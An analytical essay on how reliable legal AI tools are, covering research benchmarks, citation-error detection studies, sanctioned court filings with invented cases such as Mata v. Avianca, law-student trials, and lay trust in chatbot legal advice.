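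Drozdov and colleagues argue that a partly correct research answer has little value, since one missed exception can reverse the conclusion. That seems right for a tenant who acts on the answer directly, but a lawyer who uses it as a starting point for further research may save a lot of time with an answer that is 85% complete. This test didn't include the newest models, so its pass rates probably understate what the best tools can now do.

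Independent evidence on commercial legal products is more limited. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the 50-state survey features of Westlaw and Lexis+, which compare the law across states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and scored the answers against a compilation by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped develop, scored 83%.

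The comparison may be too harsh on the commercial products. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to cut most of the context from the questions they gave it. The government's compilation also had gaps, and the researchers corrected for them only when scoring STARA, which raised its accuracy to 92%. Both products still fell well short of their marketing, which promised comprehensive surveys in a fraction of the usual time.

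Vendors also publish their own results. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how experienced attorneys reviewed Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is a vice president at Thomson Reuters, and the tasks came from the company's own benchmark. A vendor's test can use realistic work that outsiders don't have, but the vendor chooses both the tasks and what to publish.

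An error rate means little unless we know how often a person would make a mistake on the same task. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared three legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 American research questions. The lawyers averaged 71% for accuracy and the AI products 79% to 81%, according to a summary by Xira. The legal products were no more accurate than ChatGPT, and LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four products scored within four points of each other.

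These scores look much better than the 42.9% in *Legal Research Bench*, even though they come from older models. But the earlier test counted an answer as accurate if it was substantively correct and contained nothing wrong, while *Legal Research Bench* also required it to include everything on the attorneys' list.

### Errors that a reader can see

Williams's distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission matters for the *d* in the checking rule. A reader who looks closely enough can find an error of commission, such as a false statement. Software can help the reader find it, and two 2026 studies measured how much.

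Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from real appellate briefs written before 2022, altered some of the citations in half of them, and added 300 AI-written descriptions of court holdings. They asked AI systems with search tools to find the errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of them. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Nearly every system found most of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names.

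GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error that the researchers had planted. For Claude Code, a commercial agent running Claude Opus 4.8, the figure was 76.1%, but it found only 62.8% of the planted errors. A law firm could prefer either tool, because false alarms take time to check and a missed error may reach the judge.

Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the free database that the systems searched. It lacked 132 of the correct citations in the test, and one weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged about two-thirds of those as fabricated. Page numbers are also hard to check because many appear only in paid databases. Liu and colleagues note that commercial providers may charge up to $100 for a query, whereas Canada has a free national database of court judgments. The cost of checking a citation therefore depends on the country and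 on who checks it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that the non-profit Free Law Project offers for this in the United States.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models could detect faulty citations to real cases. Verma either replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or changed only the page number, then showed 14 model configurations the cited text and asked whether it supported the claim. The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. They tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic even if it did not support the claim, and a hurried human reader could easily make the same mistake.

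False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare. In Verma's test on court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4.1% of valid citations, the lowest rate of any model, and caught 36.5% of wrong pages. Suppose a firm runs it on 1,000 citations, of which 20 have the wrong page. It would catch about seven of those, miss the other 13, and flag about 40 good citations. A lawyer who opened every flagged case would find nothing wrong in about six out of seven, and might soon stop looking carefully.

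### Errors that a reader cannot see

Neither study tested for missing cases, because a checker that looks only at a document's citations can't flag a case the document leaves out. Yet omissions are a large share of current tools' errors. In *Legal Research Bench*, models missed at least one of the most important requirements, such as the central legal conclusion, on 29.5% of questions. Only 4.3% of answers met every requirement and failed solely because of a bad source. A lawyer who only verified the links would have caught those bad sources but could have overlooked many of the missed requirements.

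In the 50-state test, the two commercial products had similar accuracy but made different kinds of errors. Westlaw AI found 91% of the state laws on the government's list, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong according to that list. Lexis+ AI was right on 69% of its "yes" answers but missed 71% of the laws. A lawyer could remove the wrong entries from Westlaw's list by opening each statute it cites, which is tedious but straightforward. Doing the same with the Lexis+ list would not reveal that most of the relevant states were missing.

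Tools also omit law that is no longer in force. Courts usually decide a dispute under the law as it stood at the relevant time, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that half of 156,650 Thai decisions cited law that had since changed. They gave 13 open models either the old text or the current one. When a section had been amended, models given the current text scored 0.25 points lower on a ten-point scale than those given the old text. When the legislature had repealed the section, so that a search of current law would return nothing, the score fell by 0.79 points. Even with a search tool covering the correct date, the proprietary models they tested cited only 69% to 88% of the sections that the courts had relied on.

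For people without a lawyer, a referral to local help may be the most useful thing missing from an AI tool's answer. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reports that 23 models tested on everyday civil legal problems met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services. A tenant given a clear, accurate explanation of eviction law may never learn that a free legal clinic is nearby.

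### Williams's argument that the evidence is missing

Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, argues that nobody yet has the evidence needed to rely on legal AI appropriately. Courts and bar associations require lawyers to understand what a tool can and cannot do, and to verify its output in proportion to the tool and the task. To do this, Williams says, a lawyer must know how often the tool fails on that task, how serious the errors are, and how easy they are to detect. Williams finds that existing studies measure only how often particular tools fail at single points in time, with methods too different to compare. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

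According to Williams, institutions have responded with procedures such as training courses, checklists, pilot projects and mandatory human review. These can show that someone followed a process, but not that the process catches errors. A lawyer at one firm filed AI-invented material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification. Williams argues that this happened because the policy did not say how much verification the tool and the task required. That may be too generous to the lawyer, since looking up each citation would have been enough and needs no research on error rates.

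Williams contrasts this with document review in litigation, where the parties may have to search millions of emails for those relevant to a case. Courts have accepted software for this work, known as technology-assisted review, for more than a decade, because lawyers can measure its reliability:

*recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents*

*precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents selected*

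Suppose the software selects 1,200 documents out of 10,000, and reviewers find that 900 of the 1,200 are relevant. To estimate what the software missed, they read a random 880 of the 8,800 rejected documents and find ten relevant ones, which implies about 100 among all the rejected documents. Precision is 75% (900 of 1,200) and recall is about 90% (900 of about 1,000).

Williams identifies three conditions for using statistical methods. The set of documents is fixed, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate, so finding 90% may be good enough. A generated brief meets none of them. Each brief is unique, checking it fully may take as much work as writing it, and a court will not excuse one invented case because the other 19 are real. Williams concludes that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document, and that a judgment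 about one output does not carry over to the next.

### Objections to the argument

That conclusion goes too far, because failure rates can be measured even when every case is unique, as hospitals do for types of surgical operation. Drozdov and colleagues sampled legal research questions and estimated the best model's pass rate at 42.9%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Williams's own proposals include measuring failure rates for each task, which would make no sense if statistics did not apply to generated text. But a lawyer cannot tell from a failure rate whether a particular brief is bad. Likewise, in document review, a recall of 90% does not identify the missing emails.

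Research has also begun to measure the other two quantities, severity and detectability. *Legal Research Bench* gives more weight to some requirements than others, which is a rough measure of severity. Liu and colleagues and Verma measured how well software detects different kinds of error, but a law firm needs to know how often its own lawyers catch errors under normal working conditions. Worledge and colleagues' study of default judgments comes closer to that, because it recorded reviewers' mistakes with and without an AI assistant.

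Omissions are also easier to detect than Williams suggests. In the 50-state test, STARA found self-employment programmes for unemployed people, or laws authorising them, that the government's attorneys had missed in five states. Those attorneys work in teams for more than six months on each annual compilation. A second, independent search revealed their omissions, and the researchers then had to verify only the differences between the two sets of results.

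Two overlapping searches can be used to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose one tool finds 40 relevant cases, another finds 30, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The second tool found half of the first tool's cases, so it probably found about half of all relevant cases, and the total would be about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are still missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if the tools tend to miss the same cases, as they may if they search the same database or use the same language model.

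Omissions are even easier to find when a tool works from a fixed set of documents, because everything it should have mentioned is in the file. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes software that points reviewers to facts missing from a summary of a witness's testimony and to claims the testimony does not support. In this respect, summarizing a deposition is more like document review than open-ended research.

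Lawyers can often decide what to check without knowing precise error rates. In the $10 example, looking up citations was worthwhile if the fabrication rate was above one in 475, so a lawyer using GPT-5.1 did not need to know whether the true rate was 2% or 7%. Better evidence matters more for expensive checks, such as repeating a search for missed cases, where a modest change in *p* or *d* can determine whether the check is worthwhile.

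Williams's claims about specific products and users are better supported. Most of the 2026 tests covered general models in set-ups built by researchers, and a legal product may use a different model, search a better database or change its software without notice. General rankings are not a good substitute for a legal test either. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared their results with a widely used index of overall AI ability. The index separated strong models from weak ones, but its ranking of the top eight had little relation to how well they handled Thai law.

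The gap is widest for people without a lawyer. Most benchmark questions come from legal experts, who know which facts matter and what to call them. Das and colleagues found that systems generally hallucinated less on experts' questions than on those written from the viewpoint of citizens or civil officers. In a separate set of hand-drafted questions, error rates were high for those containing a false assumption. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* warns that a model may accept a user's mistaken idea of the law and build its whole answer on it. A tenant who wrongly believes that a landlord must always give 60 days' notice could get a well-written letter with genuine citations and no legal basis. Williams found no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing, so even a rough value of *d* is unknown for them.

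## When lawyers, law students and judges rely too much

Courts still find invented cases in lawyers' filings, and occasionally in judges' own orders, even though a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and the legal press has warned since 2023 that AI tools invent cases. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without looking for or weighing contrary evidence, is sometimes the cause, and commentators often blame it. But haste, ignorance of the tool and dishonesty can also lead a lawyer to file invented cases, so their presence in a brief doesn't by itself show that automation bias was the cause.

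### Four causes of the same bad filing

Suppose a lawyer files a brief that cites a case ChatGPT invented. The lawyer showed automation bias if they knew that chatbots invent cases and had time to check, but felt no need to because the answer looked finished. A lawyer who meant to check but ran out of time was hasty, and would probably have filed a trainee's memo unread too. A lawyer who thought ChatGPT searched a database of real cases reasoned sensibly from a false belief about the tool. A lawyer who suspects that the case is fake but files it anyway, or defends it later, is being dishonest.

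| Cause | What the lawyer thinks | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | It can be wrong, but this looks fine | A check that someone makes every time, whether or not anything looks wrong |
| Haste | I should check this, but it's due | Earlier drafts, or quicker ways to check |
| Ignorance of the tool | It only cites real cases | Training, or clearer product information |
| Dishonesty | This may be fake, but nobody will look | Penalties and a real chance of getting caught |

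Lawyers can misunderstand even an AI product made for them. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes an outside lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose invented authorities appeared in eight filings. She wrongly believed that the AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. A lawyer may also rely on AI without having decided to use it. guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, quotes a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

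Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case involving haste. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes a case involving dishonesty. A Colorado lawyer discovered fake citations before a hearing, did not tell the judge, and falsely blamed an intern.

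Automation bias is harder to establish from a court record, because it means the lawyer never thought to check. Two kinds of evidence would help. Court records sometimes show whether the lawyer had contrary evidence and dismissed it, but they almost never show whether the same lawyer checks work from people more carefully. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent and promised not to do it again. He then cited, in one justice's words, "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". Ignorance cannot explain the repeat, but haste or indifference could explain it just as well as automation bias could.

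Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, argues that persuasive, fluent output encourages lawyers to defer to it. That is plausible, but court incidents can't be used to test it because they don't show what the same lawyers would have done with an equally fluent memo from a colleague.

### Mata, Withers and a judge's orders

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several cases that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had done the research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. According to Judge Kevin Castel's sanctions order of June 2023, Schwartz took ChatGPT for a kind of search engine and did not think it could make up cases. Not understanding the tool was more excusable then, three months after ChatGPT's release, than it would be now. LoDuca never used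 ChatGPT, but he relied too much on Schwartz. He edited the brief's style and read none of the cases it cited.

Schwartz had also looked for one of the cases himself and failed to find it. He testified that he supposed it was unpublished, under appeal or hard to access. This comes close to automation bias in the strict sense, because he had contrary evidence and explained it away. He asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that it was. His asking may show misplaced faith in the tool, or it may show that he already had doubts.

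The airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the cases either. When the court demanded copies, Schwartz and LoDuca filed text that ChatGPT had generated. Castel found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty, citing "acts of conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court, as quoted by Vaquill. Conscious avoidance means strongly suspecting something and taking care not to confirm it. Someone with automation bias has no such suspicion, or quickly dismisses it. The penalty was mostly for what the lawyers did after they had good reason to stop trusting ChatGPT, although the case became famous as a story about trusting it too much.

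In December 2025, Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi issued an *Order to Show Cause* in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a contract dispute. The order raised "serious concerns" that both sides had cited fictitious authorities, the city in two filings and the plaintiff in one. Aycock acted on her own initiative, so it seems that neither side had reported the other's suspect citations.

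eDiscovery Today's *Lawyers on Both Sides of a Case Cite Fake Hallucinated Cases* (2026) explains how the work was divided. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer used AI for research and drafting, and a local lawyer approved the filings without checking the citations. In June 2026 Aycock sanctioned all four. Her ruling blamed their practice of "blindly relying on technology", according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*.

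That phrase is a better fit for the two lawyers who used AI than for the two who did not. The local lawyers relied on a colleague, as they might have with a brief written without AI. Each side's filings named two lawyers, and apparently neither of them checked the citations.

One firm in *Withers* had the written policy mentioned earlier, which required independent verification of AI output. Ignorance is therefore a weaker explanation for its lawyer's failure to check than haste or automation bias. Williams blames the policy's vagueness, but a simpler explanation is that it left the check to the person who had just read a convincing draft. If automation bias was the cause, that person would have felt the least need to check. A rule that someone else must attach a copy of every cited opinion before filing would work even if nobody suspected an error, and it would have exposed the fictitious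 cases both sides cited.

Judges can also rely too much on AI tools. In October 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out Judge Henry Wingate's injunction against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges, and gave the case to another judge. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that Wingate's orders cited fabricated parties, invented quotations and a nonexistent case. Law360's *'Grave Errors'* reports that the appeals court called the errors "extraordinarily grave".

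Wingate had explained one of the orders a year earlier, in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. He wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that an early version went onto the public docket without the usual reviews. If so, the errors got through because his chambers skipped a step that every order should go through, with or without AI, and not because Wingate studied the tool's output and deferred to it. Automation bias may still explain why the clerk left the errors in. An invented party is about the easiest error to catch, because the court's file lists the real parties.

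In all three cases, the AI error got through because at least one person relied on another person's work without checking it. Training lawyers to be more sceptical of AI would not have fixed this part of the problem.

### What the hallucination database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC, started a public database of such cases in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem in court. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases worldwide, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

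The most recent breakdown by lawyers and self-represented litigants covers only the United States. Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October 2026, when 1,492 of the 2,184 entries were American. Of these, 885 (59%) involved self-represented litigants, 587 (39%) involved lawyers, and about 20 involved others, including judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses. The split has been fairly stable. Based on figures in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026), lawyers accounted for 40% of the American entries from 2025 and 38% of those from the first seven months of 2026.

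Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Many entries record only a warning, not a sanction. The entries also contain occasional coding errors. Stanford CIS (2025) removed three of 117 American entries labelled as lawyers' cases because two involved people without a lawyer and one was a duplicate.

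The database is good evidence that the problem exists and that legal products do not eliminate it. Of the 587 lawyer entries, 117 name a tool, and about 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers. *Commit or Abstain?* adds an October 2026 case in which the author of several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. However, most lawyer entries do not name the tool, so the data cannot show which products are safer.

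Nor can the count give a rate. To turn it into the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a hallucination, we would need two more numbers:

*rate = entries ÷ (share of bad filings that end up in the database × number of AI-assisted filings)*

Suppose American lawyers have filed a million AI-assisted documents and the database includes half of the bad ones. Its 587 entries then imply 1,174 bad filings, a rate of about 0.1%. If lawyers have filed only 100,000 such documents and the database includes 5% of the bad ones, the same entries imply 11,740 bad filings, or nearly 12%. The second rate is a hundred times the first, and the database contains no evidence that either is more likely.

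Researchers have started to estimate the number of AI-assisted filings, but the Stanford study of California lawsuits covers only complaints, which cite few cases. Fake citations are more likely in briefs filed later in a case.

The share of bad filings that courts notice is even less certain and probably varies a lot. An opponent with a well-paid legal team has the means and motive to check every citation, while one without a lawyer may not know how. If the defendant never responds, there is no opponent to object. Invented cases are also easier to spot than real cases that do not support the argument, and the latter error is more common in recent tests. The database includes misrepresented real cases, but courts have probably missed more of them than of the invented ones. Charlotin's coverage also depends on referrals, searches and access to court records, which is better in the United States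 than in most countries.

For the same reasons, the 59% and 39% do not show that people without a lawyer are more careless. They file about one in six federal civil cases, so by that measure they are heavily over-represented in the database. But they may use AI more, and judges may read their filings with more suspicion. The database also covers state courts, where far more people lack a lawyer.

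Even a complete count of bad filings would not measure over-reliance, because there is no public record of the errors that lawyers catch before filing. A lawyer who catches nine invented cases and misses one adds one entry to the database, as does a lawyer who gets only one invented case and misses it, though their over-reliance rates are 10% and 100%.

Trends are just as ambiguous. American entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 by early October 2026, a pace that would bring the full-year total to roughly 2.2 times that of 2025. In the 8am survey, the share of legal professionals using general-purpose AI at work also rose 2.2-fold. The close match is partly luck, but it shows that the count could double without any individual lawyer becoming more careless.

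More recently, the overall count has started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Some of the drop may disappear as Charlotin finds older decisions. He attributes it mostly to better AI models. If he is right, lawyers could be checking as little as before and submitting fewer errors only because the models make fewer.

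### Trials with law students

Experiments can show how many people used a tool and what they would have done without it, which court records do not. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of the early trials, with 206 students recruited from nine American law schools in 2022. Each student read three legal complaints and answered detailed questions about them, such as which actions counted as unfair debt collection. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One had no AI help, one saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, one saw AI highlighting of important words, and one had both the summary and the highlighting.

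Highlighting alone reduced students' average time by 29.7%, from 1,338 seconds without AI to 941 seconds. The summary made no significant difference to their speed, and students with both were slower than those with highlighting alone. Accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.7% in every group. Students with AI rated the complaints much as the others did, wrote explanations of similar length and were as likely to read to the end.

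The students had little chance to show automation bias, because Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had both judged ready for publication. Of the 100 complaints they started with, 58 met that standard. The experiment shows that good AI output did no measurable harm, but not what students would have done with a wrong summary.

The highlighting offers a small test of whether students missed information that the software left unhighlighted. The researchers wrote their questions independently of the highlighting, so it did not necessarily cover the answers. If students had read only the highlighted words, they should have done worse on questions whose answers lay elsewhere, but the pattern of answers did not differ significantly between the groups on any question. This is reassuring, but the students had no time limit and had the full complaint beside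 the questions, so they could easily check whether they had found the right passage.

Later trials used general chatbots and tasks closer to legal practice. Nielsen and colleagues summarise two from the University of Minnesota. In one, Choi and Schwarcz gave 48 students a language model for exam questions. It helped more with multiple-choice questions than with complex problems, and weaker students more than strong ones. Choi and Schwarcz suggested that it might even make strong students do worse, as we would expect if those students replaced their own good answers with the model's. In the other trial, Choi and colleagues trained 59 students to use a language model and set them four realistic drafting tasks. The students worked faster, sometimes much faster, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all.

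*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) comes closest to showing what happens when the AI is wrong. In the study, 127 law students completed six legal tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal research product called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, but some of o1-preview's hallucinations remained in the students' finished documents. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those working without AI.

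These students therefore accepted some false output, even though their work would be graded. The trial cannot give an over-reliance rate without a count of the hallucinations students saw and removed. Vincent AI retrieves real legal sources, so its users may have had fewer errors to catch rather than better checking habits. Both tools are also well behind current ones.

All of these trials use students in place of lawyers. Nielsen and colleagues cite two studies in which law students and judges behaved differently on the same legal task. They argue that the gap may be smaller for finding facts in a document, which is junior work and leaves less room for ideology. That is reasonable for their experiment, but less so for deciding whether to believe a legal argument. About half of their participants were in their first year of law school. Practising lawyers know more law and could lose their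 licences, so they should check more. But they also have more deadlines and may have seen many earlier answers from the same tool turn out fine, which could lead them to check less. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

### Evidence from practising lawyers and judges

Studies of practising lawyers tend to be very small or to rely on self-reports. Norkute and colleagues (2021), whose experiment led to the student trial on highlighting, timed two legally trained editors as they reviewed AI summaries of complaints. Chien and Kim (2024) gave legal professionals access to language models in a field study with 202 participants, who reported becoming more productive. Neither study measured how many AI errors the participants accepted. Reviewers in the default-judgment study by Worledge and colleagues made fewer mistakes overall with the AI assistant, but they may still have made new ones by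 following it.

The best experiments with judges involve risk scores, which are much simpler than generative AI. The Public Safety Assessment uses facts about a defendant to estimate the risk of releasing them before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial from 2017 to 2019 in which judges saw the score in only some cases. Their preliminary analysis found that the score had little effect on judges' decisions. A similar trial in Polk County, Iowa, found that the score did change decisions, making release conditions more lenient in some cases and harsher in others.

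Records from Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sentencing in 2002, suggest that judges use them selectively. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from the scores to be more lenient to young defendants and less lenient to Black defendants. The state had hoped to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison, but its overall incarceration rate did not fall. In an earlier study of people required to use such tools at work, Miller and Maloney estimated that roughly half complied only formally and often made decisions inconsistent with the tool.

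These judges do not seem to defer to machines, but the findings may not apply to drafting tools. Judges have their own views about who is dangerous, and a risk score adds a number that they can ignore. A draft opinion replaces work that the judge or clerk would otherwise do, so ignoring it means writing the opinion from scratch. Wingate's orders show that AI text can get past a judge's chambers, and Gultekin-Várkonyi mentions a similar case from July 2025, in which a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion containing invented quotations. We cannot tell from two incidents how often judges accept wrong output.

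To separate automation bias from ordinary carelessness, researchers would need to give practising lawyers or judges a memo with planted errors, telling half that an AI tool wrote it and half that a junior colleague did. If both groups missed the same number of errors, the problem would be how they review any draft. None of the trials described here made this comparison.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

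Lawyers use AI largely to save time, and checking takes time. The "verification-value paradox" that Williams describes can be written as a sum:

*time saved = time without AI − (time with AI + time checking + time fixing errors)*

Suppose a lawyer normally spends ten hours on a brief that cites 12 cases, with four hours for searching and writing and six for reading the cases. AI cuts the searching and writing to one hour, so the brief takes seven hours if the lawyer still reads every case. Replacing a case that doesn't support the point adds 40 minutes. Compared with working without AI, the lawyer saves two hours and 20 minutes if one case is bad and an hour if three are, but loses 20 minutes if five are.

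Much of the "checking" in this example is reading that a careful lawyer would have done anyway. Counting those six hours as time added by AI makes the paradox look stronger than it is. AI adds only the time spent on cases the lawyer has to discard, so the saving depends mainly on the tool's error rate. More accurate tools should therefore weaken the argument.

The example also shows why lawyers are tempted to skip the check. A lawyer who reads none of the cases finishes in one hour and saves nine. Checking properly leaves only a modest part of those nine hours, and the lawyer loses the rest every week, while the penalty for not checking may never come.

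Some gains measured in the trials weigh against the paradox. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140%. The productivity measure combined quality and speed, so a fast but poor answer would not have counted as a gain. Nielsen and colleagues found a time saving of about 30% with no loss of accuracy. The default-judgment reviewers also saved time on the requirements that take the most searching.

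This is a good reply to the claim that AI saves no time at all, but a weaker one to the claim that it saves none after proper checking. The times recorded in the trials included only the checking that students chose to do. Those who left hallucinations in their documents had evidently not checked enough, and more checking would have reduced the time they saved. In the highlighting experiment, students could confirm an answer by looking at the document in front of them, which is much quicker than finding out whether a judicial opinion supports a legal argument. A fairer test would require every participant to produce work that met the standard for filing, and compare the total time taken.

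Software can also make checking faster. The two editors in Norkute and colleagues' study took 148 seconds to review an AI summary without highlighting. They took 83 seconds, or 44% less, when the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the summary. Another kind of highlighting saved no time, so the design seems to matter. The faster kind also increased the editors' trust in the summaries, so they may have checked less thoroughly. The study had only two participants and didn't measure errors separately, so it can't rule this out.

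### The cost of relying too little

Under-reliance rarely appears in court records. A lawyer who distrusts a correct answer and spends three hours reaching it again won't have to explain this to a judge, though the client may pay for the time. Only over-reliance produces scandals, so if the profession learns from scandals, it will probably become too cautious in some areas and remain careless in others.

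Some institutions have adopted blanket rules. Williams reports that New York's policy for judges and court employees calls general-purpose AI unsuitable for legal writing and research because it may invent citations. Gultekin-Várkonyi argues for strong restraint across the legal profession. These positions made more sense when chatbots invented a large share of their citations. With the best current models, the more common fault is citing real law that does not support the point, and a rule to read every cited source would address that more directly than a ban. Charlotin, who has studied more of these failures than almost anyone, told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

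Caution also does more harm where legal help is scarce. According to Williams, low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems. If a legal aid lawyer spends an afternoon redoing research that was already correct, another client may get no help that day. The New York State Bar Association's AI task force has raised the possibility of a duty to use AI.

Lawyers who always prefer their own answer can also make more mistakes. Suppose a lawyer gets 71 of 100 research questions right and a tool gets 80, close to the averages in the Vals AI comparison, and both are right on the same 60. Only the tool is right on another 20, and only the lawyer on another 11. The lawyer would get 71 right by always overriding the tool, 80 by always deferring to it, and 91 by checking the source on those 31 questions and reading it correctly.

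## How laypeople respond to legal advice from AI

A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice usually has to judge the answer by how it reads, whereas a lawyer can check whether the cited cases support it. Most experiments on laypeople have studied how they make this judgement. In these experiments, researchers ask participants whether they would act on the advice but seldom check whether it was right.

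### Advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

Laypeople seem at least as willing to act on a chatbot's legal advice as on a lawyer's. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 288 people in total in the UK. The researchers prepared 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from a British legal forum on Reddit. Three UK lawyers, one for each field, wrote short replies, as did GPT-4o, a model then available in ChatGPT.

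In the first two experiments, each participant read all 18 questions, nine with a lawyer's answer and nine with the model's. For each answer, they rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of the 100 people in the first experiment saw whether a lawyer or the model had written each answer. The other half and all 78 people in the second experiment did not see this.

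| Group | AI advice | Lawyers' advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.26 |

Participants who weren't told the source were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice both times, with Bayes factors of about 90 and 14. Those who were told rated the two kinds of advice about equally, with a Bayes factor of 0.27, which is moderate evidence for no difference.

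The labels seem to have cancelled a preference for the model, but the evidence is thin. When Schneiders and colleagues tested whether the gap between the AI's and the lawyers' ratings differed between the two groups, the p-value was 0.04 and the Bayes factor only 1.58. The AI's rating was 0.19 points higher in the group that saw the labels, and the lawyers' rating was 0.56 points higher, perhaps because people felt they ought to trust a lawyer. As in Aydin and Malle's experiments, learning that advice came from an AI did not seem to stop people following it.

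The half-point gap may matter less than participants' overall confidence. On average, they rated single paragraphs of advice from either source about 7 out of 9. They were judging someone else's problem and had nothing to lose, so they might be more careful with their own.

In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed who had written each answer. Given one answer from a lawyer and one from the AI, the average participant would rate the lawyer's answer as more likely to have come from a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People in the hidden-source groups may therefore have had a slight idea of the source, but they could not have recognised it reliably.

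It is unclear why participants preferred the model's answers. The lawyers' answers were longer, averaging 170 words to the model's 124. The model's prose was harder to read, scoring 72 to the lawyers' 57 on Lix, a measure based on sentence length and long words. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken difficulty for quality. They also note that lawyers hedge, partly because a client can sue them. The property lawyer gave a tenant with a dog a useful warning that doesn't inspire confidence, saying that one possible claim was "a hard argument to make".

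Three of the model's 18 answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for the third experiment. These phrases may have raised the ratings, but they cannot explain the whole gap in the first experiment. If the model's other 15 answers had only matched the lawyers' average of 6.74, those three would have needed to average 9.68 to produce the gap, which is above the scale's maximum of 9. The equivalent figure for the second experiment is 8.38, which is possible but unlikely.

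### A question that names the wrong statute

One of the traffic questions shows how a confident answer can go wrong. A man gets stuck on a speed bump, blocks the road and runs away from an angry driver. He receives a ticket for breaking "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law", but no British statute has that name.

The model accepted it anyway, replying that this section makes it an offence to obstruct the road unnecessarily and that the man's fear of the other driver could be relevant to his defence. The lawyer presumed that the ticket meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaches of the traffic restrictions on a particular road. On that reading, the man may have committed the offence by leaving his car where waiting was restricted. He could be fined up to £1,000, and his fear would be mitigation, meaning a reason for a lower penalty.

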